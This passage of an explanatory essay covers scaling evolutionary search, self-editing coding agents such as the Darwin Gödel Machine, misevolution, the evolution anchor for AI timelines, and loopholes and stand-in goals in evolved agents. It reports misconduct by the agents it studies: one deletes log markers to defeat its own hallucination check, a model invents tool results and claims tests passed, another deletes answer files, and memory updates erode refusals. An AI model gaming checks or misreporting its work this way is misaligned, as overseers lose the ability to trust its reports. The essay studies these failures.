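Two groups have fitted formulas that relate search budget to quality. Fahradyan, Geikyan and colleagues (2025) did so for molecule design in *Towards Scaling Laws for Language Model Powered Evolutionary Algorithms*. Their formula predicts quality from the number of weights in the language model and the number of evolutionary steps. It remained accurate when they extrapolated both quantities by a factor of 2.5.

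The formula also implies that a small model can match a larger one if it is given more steps. Fahradyan and colleagues confirmed this with a model of 380 million weights, which matched the results of a model with 3.2 billion weights by using 2.3 times as many steps. If the compute per step is proportional to the size of the model, the small model needed about a quarter of the compute.

Deng and colleagues, whose agents revise formulas for ranking stocks, fitted the saturating power law to results from eight language models. Their search differs from AlphaEvolve's in that a single agent keeps revising its work, with no population. They measured quality by the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return divided by its variability, on market data that the agents had not seen. For b iterations, Deng and colleagues obtained:

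Q(b) = 26.383 + 0.430C − 25.588 b^(−0.020)

C is the model's score on a general index of capability, in standard deviations from the average of the eight models. For an average model, the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 after three iterations and 1.95 after ten. Extrapolated, it gives 3.05 after 100 and 4.10 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in iterations adds about 1.1 to the ratio.

The plateau in this formula has no practical meaning. It lies at about 26.4 for an average model, while the highest average that Deng and colleagues observed was 2.66. With an exponent of 0.020, halving the remaining gap would take 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many iterations. A logarithmic curve, which has no plateau, fitted the data equally well. The measurements cover only three, six and ten iterations. Returns per iteration diminished within that range, but that range is too short to establish whether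 the search would ever saturate.

A stronger language model mainly raises the whole curve. One standard deviation of capability adds 0.43 to the Sharpe ratio, about what an average model gains by going from three iterations to seven. Letting capability also change the rate of improvement hardly improved the fit. More search can therefore make up for a weaker model, sometimes cheaply. On an overall score combining the Sharpe ratio with two other measures, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 83 after ten iterations, compared with 75 for Claude Opus 5 after three, at about one sixteenth of the cost. But Claude Opus 5 reached 92.5 when it also had ten iterations.

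A strong model is particularly useful at the start of a search. Deng and colleagues used GLM-5.3 for the first three iterations and the weaker Qwen3.7-Plus for the other seven, then swapped the two models. The search scored 76.4 when it began with GLM-5.3 and 72.3 when it began with Qwen3.7-Plus. In the second case, seven iterations with GLM-5.3 did not fully make up for the poor start. This agrees with their earlier finding that five short searches beat one long one, since several starts give a better chance of a good one.

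## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that evolve their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a fixed problem, but it doesn't change the system that writes the edits. A self-improving coding agent edits its own code. If it gets better at programming, it may also get better at improving itself, and gains could then build on one another.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes an ideal self-improving program, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system, the DGM, edits an agent's code, tries the new agent on programming tasks and stores it if it works. The DGM keeps a varied collection of candidates, as do MAP-Elites and POET, which Jeff Clune, one of the DGM's developers,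 also worked on.

### How an agent edits itself

Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program around it. The program gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the results back. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration of the DGM creates one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
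2. Have a separate language model read the log of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score α, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on n, its number of working children:

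weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which contains real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages. A run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so some of the gain on the 50 tasks was luck or specialisation.

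The model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, which might have let agents store the answers in their code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### What evolved and what stayed fixed

The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and had a language model choose the best. The better agents cost more to run than the first agent, so some of the improvement may have come from using more compute on each task.

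The DGM never changed the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. It therefore evolved better ways of using a model, and the model limited what these methods could achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with other language models. The SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. The Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini, and its advantage almost disappeared with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Some of the improvements evidently suited the model the agent had evolved with.

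### How much self-improvement contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
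| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without self-modification, the search still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. An ordinary evolutionary search with a fixed source of mutations could therefore achieve most of the improvement. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent.

The full DGM had an advantage in this comparison because it cost more than twice as much as the versions without an archive or without self-modification, which cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there doesn't depend on one lucky run.

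A more direct sign of self-improvement is how often an edit produced an agent that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, this happened 51.3% of the time in the full DGM and 32.5% of the time when the first agent made every edit. The rate was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves, so self-modification helped only when the search could return to earlier agents.

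The version with a fixed editor improved early and then slowed down. The full DGM found its best SWE-bench agent after iteration 56, and two of that agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, much like the stepping stones in MAP-Elites. Because of this late improvement, the run shows no clear plateau, but 80 iterations are too few to establish how the curve continues, and Zhang and colleagues leave that question open.

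### Choosing parents by their descendants

Several other systems use the same basic idea. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA has the best agent so far make the next edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) changes how the search picks parents. The DGM favours agents with high scores, on the assumption that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption is weak. The correlation between the DGM's measure of an agent and the best result among its descendants was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

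HGM instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, as in this example.

| Agent | Its own results | Its descendants' results | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 20 of 50 | 43% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 57% |

A is the better programmer, but HGM is more likely to choose B as a parent. The pooled rate correlated with the best descendant's result at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues removed the test results most directly related to the outcome they wanted to predict. HGM also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak agent early and save compute.

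Wang and colleagues gave each system up to 800 evaluations, where one evaluation is one agent attempting one task.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Failed after 360 evaluations | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads the DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, which is weak evidence that it finds better agents. The saving in processor time is much larger and comes partly from running edits and tests in parallel.

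A larger run used 8,000 evaluations on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the language model. The share of tasks solved rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. The evolved agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for the first agent, so much of the improvement carried over. The larger run gained fewer percentage points than the smaller one despite using ten times as many evaluations, but the two runs don't form a scaling curve because the larger one started from a higher score and used different tasks.

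The two experiments show how much the language model matters. With GPT-5 mini, the agent scored 53.2% before any evolution, slightly more than the DGM reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two weeks of evolution. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of tasks.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM decides what an agent should change next using a fixed procedure that its designers wrote for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that proposes and makes changes, and it can edit both.

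On Polyglot this brought no advantage. Over the same 80 iterations, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, while the DGM rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents did better on other kinds of task. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, they reached 71% accuracy on new papers, while the original DGM scored zero in its median run. But a DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant.

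Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers allowed each one 50 attempts to produce a better grader and kept its improvement procedure fixed. They also transferred the two parts of the program separately.

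| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Task-solving part only | 10 points |
| Improvement procedure only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a search can evolve a better way of searching. The evolved procedures recorded which changes had worked and stored notes for later iterations, and both practices are useful for almost any task.

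The size of the gain is misleading, however, because the initial grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. An improvement procedure could gain many points just by fixing that. The advantage also shrank with a larger budget. When Zhang and colleagues let the procedures keep changing for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier evolution gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but there was little sign that the gains kept compounding.

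Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest the fixed set of tasks and scoring may be responsible. They plot progress against iterations, but evolved agents can make more model calls per iteration than early ones, so progress per unit of compute may have slowed sooner.

In a further experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. They rediscovered standard methods for balancing successful parents against neglected ones. Their average score across paper review and robot training was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant.

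### A scaling claim based on 12 steps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about compute in *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs*. Their "evolution-scaling hypothesis" holds that the best performance a system can reach always rises when it has more compute for improving itself. They tested this with A-Evolve, which revises a single system rather than a population. One language model carries out tasks, and another studies the failures, writes tools and notes, and keeps only changes that pass its tests.

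The test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the improvements. With A-Evolve, performance rose steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of improvement steps from 1 to 12, with ten task attempts per step. With a simpler method, which stores workflows from past attempts, performance soon levelled off. In their main comparison, the agent completed 64% of the tasks with A-Evolve, 46% with the simpler method and 32% with neither.

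Twelve steps are too few to show whether the gains would level off. The test set had only 50 tasks, so each task counted for two percentage points. Using a stronger model to make the improvements also raised the results, so part of the apparent scaling by evolution depends on better language models.

The hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds. Lin and colleagues define the best performance as the maximum over all strategies that fit within the budget. A larger budget allows every strategy that a smaller one does, so this maximum can never fall. The hypothesis adds only that the maximum always rises as the budget grows, though the gains could shrink toward zero.

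Wu, Xu and colleagues surveyed this area in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026). They concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They identified the central constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and the need for independent testing.

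### An agent that defeated its own check

Poor feedback can also lead a search to the wrong result, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in a separate experiment with the DGM. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long prompt, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without running anything. It might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers used the DGM to look for an agent that didn't do this.

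The researchers measured success by putting special markers in the agent's log wherever it had really used a tool. The model tended to imitate the log when it invented a result, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the result was invented. An agent could earn up to two points, averaged over three tasks, for not inventing results and for using tools properly.

After 150 iterations, one agent had earned 1.67 points by legitimate means, including code that found and removed invented results. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. This kept the check from detecting anything but did not fix the underlying problem.

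The score alone could not have exposed this, but the DGM saves every code change in an agent's line of descent, and the change that produced this agent showed how it had avoided detection. A comment in the new code describes a switch to a more structured log format. It is unclear whether the language model set out to defeat the check or did so while tidying up, but selection would have rewarded the edit in either case.

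Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. The agents gamed the check more often when they could see this code. Hiding an evaluator therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem, especially when the agent can edit the records that the evaluator reads.

### Safety behaviour that decayed as agents updated themselves

An agent can also lose good behaviour that its score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, and they looked for it in agents that update their model weights, memory, tools or workflow. Most of these agents revise a single system rather than evolving a population, but they too keep changes that seem to help with tasks.

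The largest measured drop in refusals involved memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any memory to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights didn't change. The comparison doesn't show whether particular strategies weakened the refusals or any long block of coding advice would have.

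A second memory experiment tested whether agents repeat actions that earned good feedback in the past, even when those actions don't serve the people involved. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they had received. In a customer service case, for instance, the history might show that refunds earned high ratings, and the agent might then offer a refund nobody had requested. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose such actions in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, this figure doesn't show how often agents would accumulate such memories in ordinary use. They observed similar behaviour when they simulated the interactions, but on a smaller scale.

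Shao and colleagues found that agents that built their own tools created and reused ones with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. When agents looked for tools online, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. Safety could also decline when an automatic search rearranged an agent's workflow.

In the experiments on model weights, Shao and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had set themselves. They measured the models' safety every ten steps, and it tended to fall as training continued. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

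None of these procedures rewarded unsafe behaviour, but they measured success at tasks without checking whether the agent still refused harmful requests. A change that weakened refusals could therefore survive if it helped with the tasks or did not affect them. Testing each new version for safety as well as ability would expose some of these changes, provided the agent could not interfere with the test.

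## What stopped the searches, and how far their curves can be extrapolated

Some of the searches stopped because researchers ran out of memory, time or money, and others because more compute no longer helped. The table compares the seven cases. MAP-Elites and POET have separate rows because they ran into different limits.

| Case | Range of compute | Measure of progress | Shape of the curve | Limit | What raised the limit |
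|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's genetic programming | About 130,000-fold | Human-competitive results | No usable curve, because problems and methods changed too | Rarity of working programs | Powerful instructions, credit for partial designs |
| Long genetic programming runs | Up to a million generations | Score on a fixed target | Ever smaller improvements, or a plateau | Full marks, lost variety, changes that never reached the output | Continuous targets, larger populations |
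| Geb | About 500-fold | Active genes in the most complex agent | Logarithmic | World size or neuron limit, whichever stayed fixed | Raising both together |
| MAP-Elites | Up to 20 million evaluations per run | QD-score | Rises towards a ceiling | A full grid | More cells or new features |
| POET | Up to 60,000 iterations | New courses solved | Plateau at first, later almost straight | Courses described by a few numbers | Courses generated by networks |
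| Evolved network weights | Two to a million candidates per step | Game score, accuracy or prediction loss | Diminishing returns, often still improving | Noisy steps, misleading scores | Larger populations, novelty search |
| Programs written by language models | Up to tens of thousands of model calls | Score on one problem | Levels off, for sampling sooner than for evolution | Search space, faulty evaluators | New formulations, checks for exploits |
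| Self-editing agents | Up to 200 iterations or 8,000 task attempts | Share of tasks solved | Late gains in one system, levelling off in another | Fixed language model and tasks | A stronger language model |

The figure for Geb assumes that compute grows with the total number of neurons. The widest ranges, in Koza's work and in the evolved weights, span five to six powers of ten. Koza's range doesn't yield a curve, and the evolved weights are from a small network that learned to predict text.

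### Which limits compute can remove

More compute can't help a search that has met its objective. Langdon's Boolean programs could not score any higher once they passed all 64 tests, and a MAP-Elites grid could not improve once every cell held the best possible robot. A search that stops this way has succeeded, but it can progress further only if someone chooses a new objective or, as in POET, the search generates new problems itself.

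A representation that is too small produces the same flat curve, as it did on the uncertainty inequality. More compute does almost nothing until someone enlarges the search space. After that it is useful, because a larger space usually takes longer to search. Some searches, such as POET with its growing networks, enlarge their own representation, so they can use extra compute without a person's help.

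Agents can also run out of new challenges in their environment. The original POET could generate only a limited range of courses, so extra compute would only have exhausted them sooner. Environments written by a language model may provide new challenges for much longer, but the agent's body also limits how far it can improve.

More compute still helps when changes deep in a program rarely affect its output, but the number of trials needed rises exponentially with depth. At the rates Langdon measured in his Fibonacci trees, a search needs 7 to 28 times as many trials to get the same number of changes that affect the output when those changes are made ten levels deeper.

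Lost variety is the easiest of these problems to solve with compute, provided the compute is used to broaden the search, for example with larger populations (Langdon and Banzhaf) or fresh starts (Deng and colleagues). Using the same compute to keep running a population that has already lost its variety may achieve very little. Broadening the search also fails when the score misleads every population in the same way, as the reward did for the robot in the maze.

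More compute makes a search more likely to exploit a flaw in its evaluator. AdaEvolve found the loophole in the transaction scheduling task in two of 40 runs. If each run has a 5% chance of finding such a loophole, ten runs have a 40% chance of finding it at least once, and 100 runs have more than a 99% chance. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring solution, a single exploit can displace every legitimate one, and the resulting jump in the curve looks like a breakthrough.

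Removing one limit often exposes another. Once POET had richer courses, the time needed to train walkers slowed it down. A curve fitted before a new limit takes effect can't predict where that limit lies.

Formulas that fit their data well can still miss by a wide margin just outside it, even when the search hits no new limit. The power law for Lenski's bacteria predicted less than two thirds of the next fitness gain, although Fahradyan and colleagues' formula for molecule design stayed accurate when extrapolated 2.5-fold. Some forecasts about AI extrapolate evolutionary search much further, to the scale of natural evolution.

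### The argument from natural evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a large enough artificial search might do it again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out this argument in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not especially hard for an evolutionary process.
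3. Before long, computers will be able to run genetic algorithms that do as much searching as natural selection did.
4. Therefore, genetic algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

They also discuss a version that does not specify the method. If blind selection could find intelligence, human engineers should be able to find it too, perhaps by a different route. This version needs no estimate of compute, but it needs some independent reason to believe the engineers would succeed. Both versions depend on the second step, which is weaker than it looks.

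### Evolution may have been lucky

Observers can find themselves only where evolution produced observers, however unlikely that was. This is called an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, any intelligent inhabitants will look back and find that evolution succeeded on their planet, and there will be nobody on the other planets to report a failure.

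Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two approaches with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. One person learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from the people created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails.

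Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number exactly cancels that factor, so she ends with even odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers. If we start from equal odds, it would make easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as the alternative that intelligence had a one-in-10^1000 chance of evolving. Many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't favour easy evolution in this way if the group we are treated as sampled from consists of evolved intelligent beings, so people who use it have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't produce.

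One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors developed whatever human intelligence requires, so finding similar abilities in other lineages suggests that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals is probably not extremely hard. It doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, or to get from an animal like a crow to a human.

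The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing all n within time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and may have 1.1 billion left, a total of 5.5 billion. Among similar planets where intelligence does evolve, the share on which it evolves at least this early is:

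(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and about two in ten billion for 100, so human evolution probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps. But the calculation limits the number of steps, not their difficulty, and a single step with odds of one in a trillion would still fit Earth's timing.

The physicist Brandon Carter was more pessimistic. He inferred from the same dates that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that most planets never produce it. Nothing obvious connects the two timescales, so they probably differ greatly. If intelligence typically evolved in much less than a star's lifetime, it should have appeared on Earth earlier.

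Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence strongly supports the second step under the Self-Indication Assumption and gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

### How much computing evolution did

For the third step, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years. They started with 10^19 insects and generously assumed that each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, for a total of 10^24. Multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations to simulate one neuron for one second. Models that treat groups of neurons together may need only about one operation per neuron, and the most detailed models need about 10^10.

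They then estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to finish the whole simulation in a year. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because simulating 10^25 neurons at one operation per neuron per second, sped up a billionfold, takes 10^34 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. They considered this far out of reach, even if computer hardware kept improving at its historical rate for another century.

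Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive. As Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain, the draft uses six biological comparisons to estimate the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The largest is the "evolution anchor":

10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

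The first number is the time since animals with neurons first appeared. The second, 10^25 operations per second, is the number of animals alive at any moment multiplied by the computation in each one's nervous system. For example, 10^21 worms would give this rate if each worm's nervous system performed 10^4 operations per second. The other estimate also contains the figure 10^25, but as a number of neurons. If that many neurons were alive at any time, Cotra's figure would amount to one operation per second per neuron.

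Cotra treated 10^41 as an upper range because engineers should not need more computation than evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. She thought the real requirement was probably many powers of ten lower. But 10^41 was not a strict maximum, because she left a 10% chance that all six comparisons were far too low.

### From the largest training run to 10^41 operations

The largest training run with a public estimate appears to be OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. It took nearly 10^27 operations, according to a New York Times figure that Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: AI Loops 101*. The research group Epoch AI had previously listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest run so far and used more than 100,000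 GPUs.

The evolution anchor is therefore 10^14 times as large as this run. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows at the same rate:

years needed = ln(10^14) / ln(2.5) = 32.2 / 0.916 ≈ 35

A run would then match the evolution anchor in about 2061. An objection that raises or lowers the target moves that date by 2.5 years for each factor of ten.

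Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the gap would close in 20 years. But if the compute used for a training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would need the entire supply within seven years. About a third of the growth since 2018 has also come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

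Growth could also fall below 2.5-fold a year. It was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant. Closing the gap would take 47 years at twofold growth, and 94 years at the older rate that Shulman and Bostrom used, a factor of ten every 6.7 years.

Thirty-five years of uninterrupted growth is a strong assumption in any case. Using 10^14 times as much compute in a run of the same length would take 10^19 of today's GPUs, more than a billion for every person alive. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from better hardware, and the recent sales figures are not evidence that chips can improve that much.

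The measured curves give no reason to expect human-level intelligence after another factor of 10^14 in compute. If Geb's logarithmic line held that far, its most complex agent would go from about 16 active genes to 45. Under Stimpson's assumptions, the same increase would let genetic programming find programs 56 statements longer. Neither extrapolation deserves much trust, but they show that the forecast of human-level intelligence is based on the one known case of natural evolution producing it, not on how artificial searches have scaled.

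### Objections to the estimate

The table shows how far some of the main objections would move the date. Only the first row is an existing estimate. The others apply illustrative factors to it, assuming compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Assumption | Operations needed | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor as it stands | 10^41 | 35 |
| Environments cost 1,000 times as much as brains | 10^44 | 43 |
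| Intelligence evolves on one planet in a million | 10^47 | 50 |
| Better selection saves five powers of ten | 10^36 | 23 |
| Better selection saves ten powers of ten | 10^31 | 10 |

Both estimates count only the computation in nervous systems, but a programmer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. An environment that needs as much computation as the brains would only double the total and delay the date by about nine months, but detailed physics could need far more. Using real robots would avoid the simulation but, as Shulman and Bostrom note, might take millions of years, because robots can't run faster than real time.

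They doubt, however, that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. Abstract problems or simple games might test an agent with far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain over its lifetime. The correct figure could then be lower than 10^41 even with the environment included. The POET experiments suggest a problem with this argument, because a simple environment takes less compute to run but also runs out of new challenges more easily.

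Evolution also didn't select specifically for intelligence, which lowers the figure. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could select directly for reasoning and gradually make the tests harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might lower the figure by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to tell which.

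Past experiments make the largest of these savings implausible for Cotra's figure. Cutting 10^41 operations by 25 powers of ten leaves 10^16, about a tenth of the processor cycles Koza's group used to reproduce six circuit patents. An operation and a cycle are similar enough for this rough comparison. A designer who selects directly for intelligence by rewarding a particular test also needs an evaluator that a very large search can't fool. Natural evolution doesn't have this problem, because an animal can't survive by exploiting an error in a scoring program.

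The selection effect can only raise the figure. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, a search that repeats Earth's history once will probably fail, and a good chance of success would take about a million repetitions. At one in 10^1000, no realistic amount of compute would be enough. The evidence from octopuses and crows suggests most of this risk lies before the first nervous systems or after the cleverest animals. A designer can avoid the earlier risk by starting with artificial neurons, if they can do what real ones do.

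Designers can also start from models trained on human text, as AlphaEvolve does, and this could lower the figure more than any other change. Evolved brains produced that text, so a search that starts from such a model doesn't have to repeat their evolution. Nobody knows how many powers of ten this saves. Starting from such a model also changes what the calculation measures, because gradient descent did most of the learning.

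The GPT-6 Astra run suggests how large the saving might be. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, but that he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. If it does, training on human data achieved general intelligence with about 10^14 times less computation than the evolution anchor. That would make 10^41 a very poor guide to when such AI arrives, but we still wouldn't know whether an evolutionary search that started from nothing could ever produce it.

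## How a search can produce an agent with goals nobody specified

If an evolutionary search produced a capable agent, its designers would not have chosen the agent's goals directly. They choose a score, or in a world like Geb only the rules of survival, and the search keeps whatever does well. The result can differ from what they wanted in three ways. The designers may write a bad score, and the agent may do exactly what it rewards. The agent may pursue a goal other than the intended one because that goal happened to earn high scores during the search. Or, where there is no score, the agent may descend from agents that were selected only for surviving and spreading.

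These cases need different remedies. Correcting the score closes a loophole, but it can't remove a stand-in goal that scores as well as the intended one, and it isn't an option in a world that has no score.

### Loopholes in the score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers whose evolved programs surprised them. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994 that were made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that drove its joints. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, but the search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over.

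If a 10-metre tower topples, its midpoint moves 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds without taking a step. Falling was easy for the search to find because it requires only height, and a slightly taller tower scores slightly better. Walking was much harder to find because several joints have to move in the right order. Sims prevented creatures from scoring this way by letting each one settle before the scoring began.

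Other accounts concern GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program sometimes failed to sort lists, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the test program gave every candidate full marks. The self-editing agent that removed the markers from its own log exploited the same weakness, since its evaluator also relied on records the agent could change.

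The collection doesn't show how common such cases are, because its organisers picked the most striking from 90 submissions. They suspect that evolved programs most often surprise people because the score doesn't match what was intended. But neither the towers nor the repaired programs had goals. The fault was entirely in the specified objective, and the researchers could fix it by rewriting the score or forbidding certain behaviour. The same mistake would matter more in an agent that plans, because the agent could keep finding new ways to raise the score after the search had ended.

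### Stand-in goals

A perfect score would still not settle what the agent wants, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it does no searching. The person who designed it was one. If a search finds an agent that is itself an optimiser, they call the agent a "mesa-optimizer". Their argument that such an agent may have the wrong goal has five steps:

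1. On some tasks, a search does best by finding an agent that does its own searching, guided by an internal goal.
2. The search scores what the agent does and has no access to the goal itself.
3. Several goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation that the search tests.
4. The search may favour a stand-in over the specified objective, because a stand-in is simpler or quicker to pursue.
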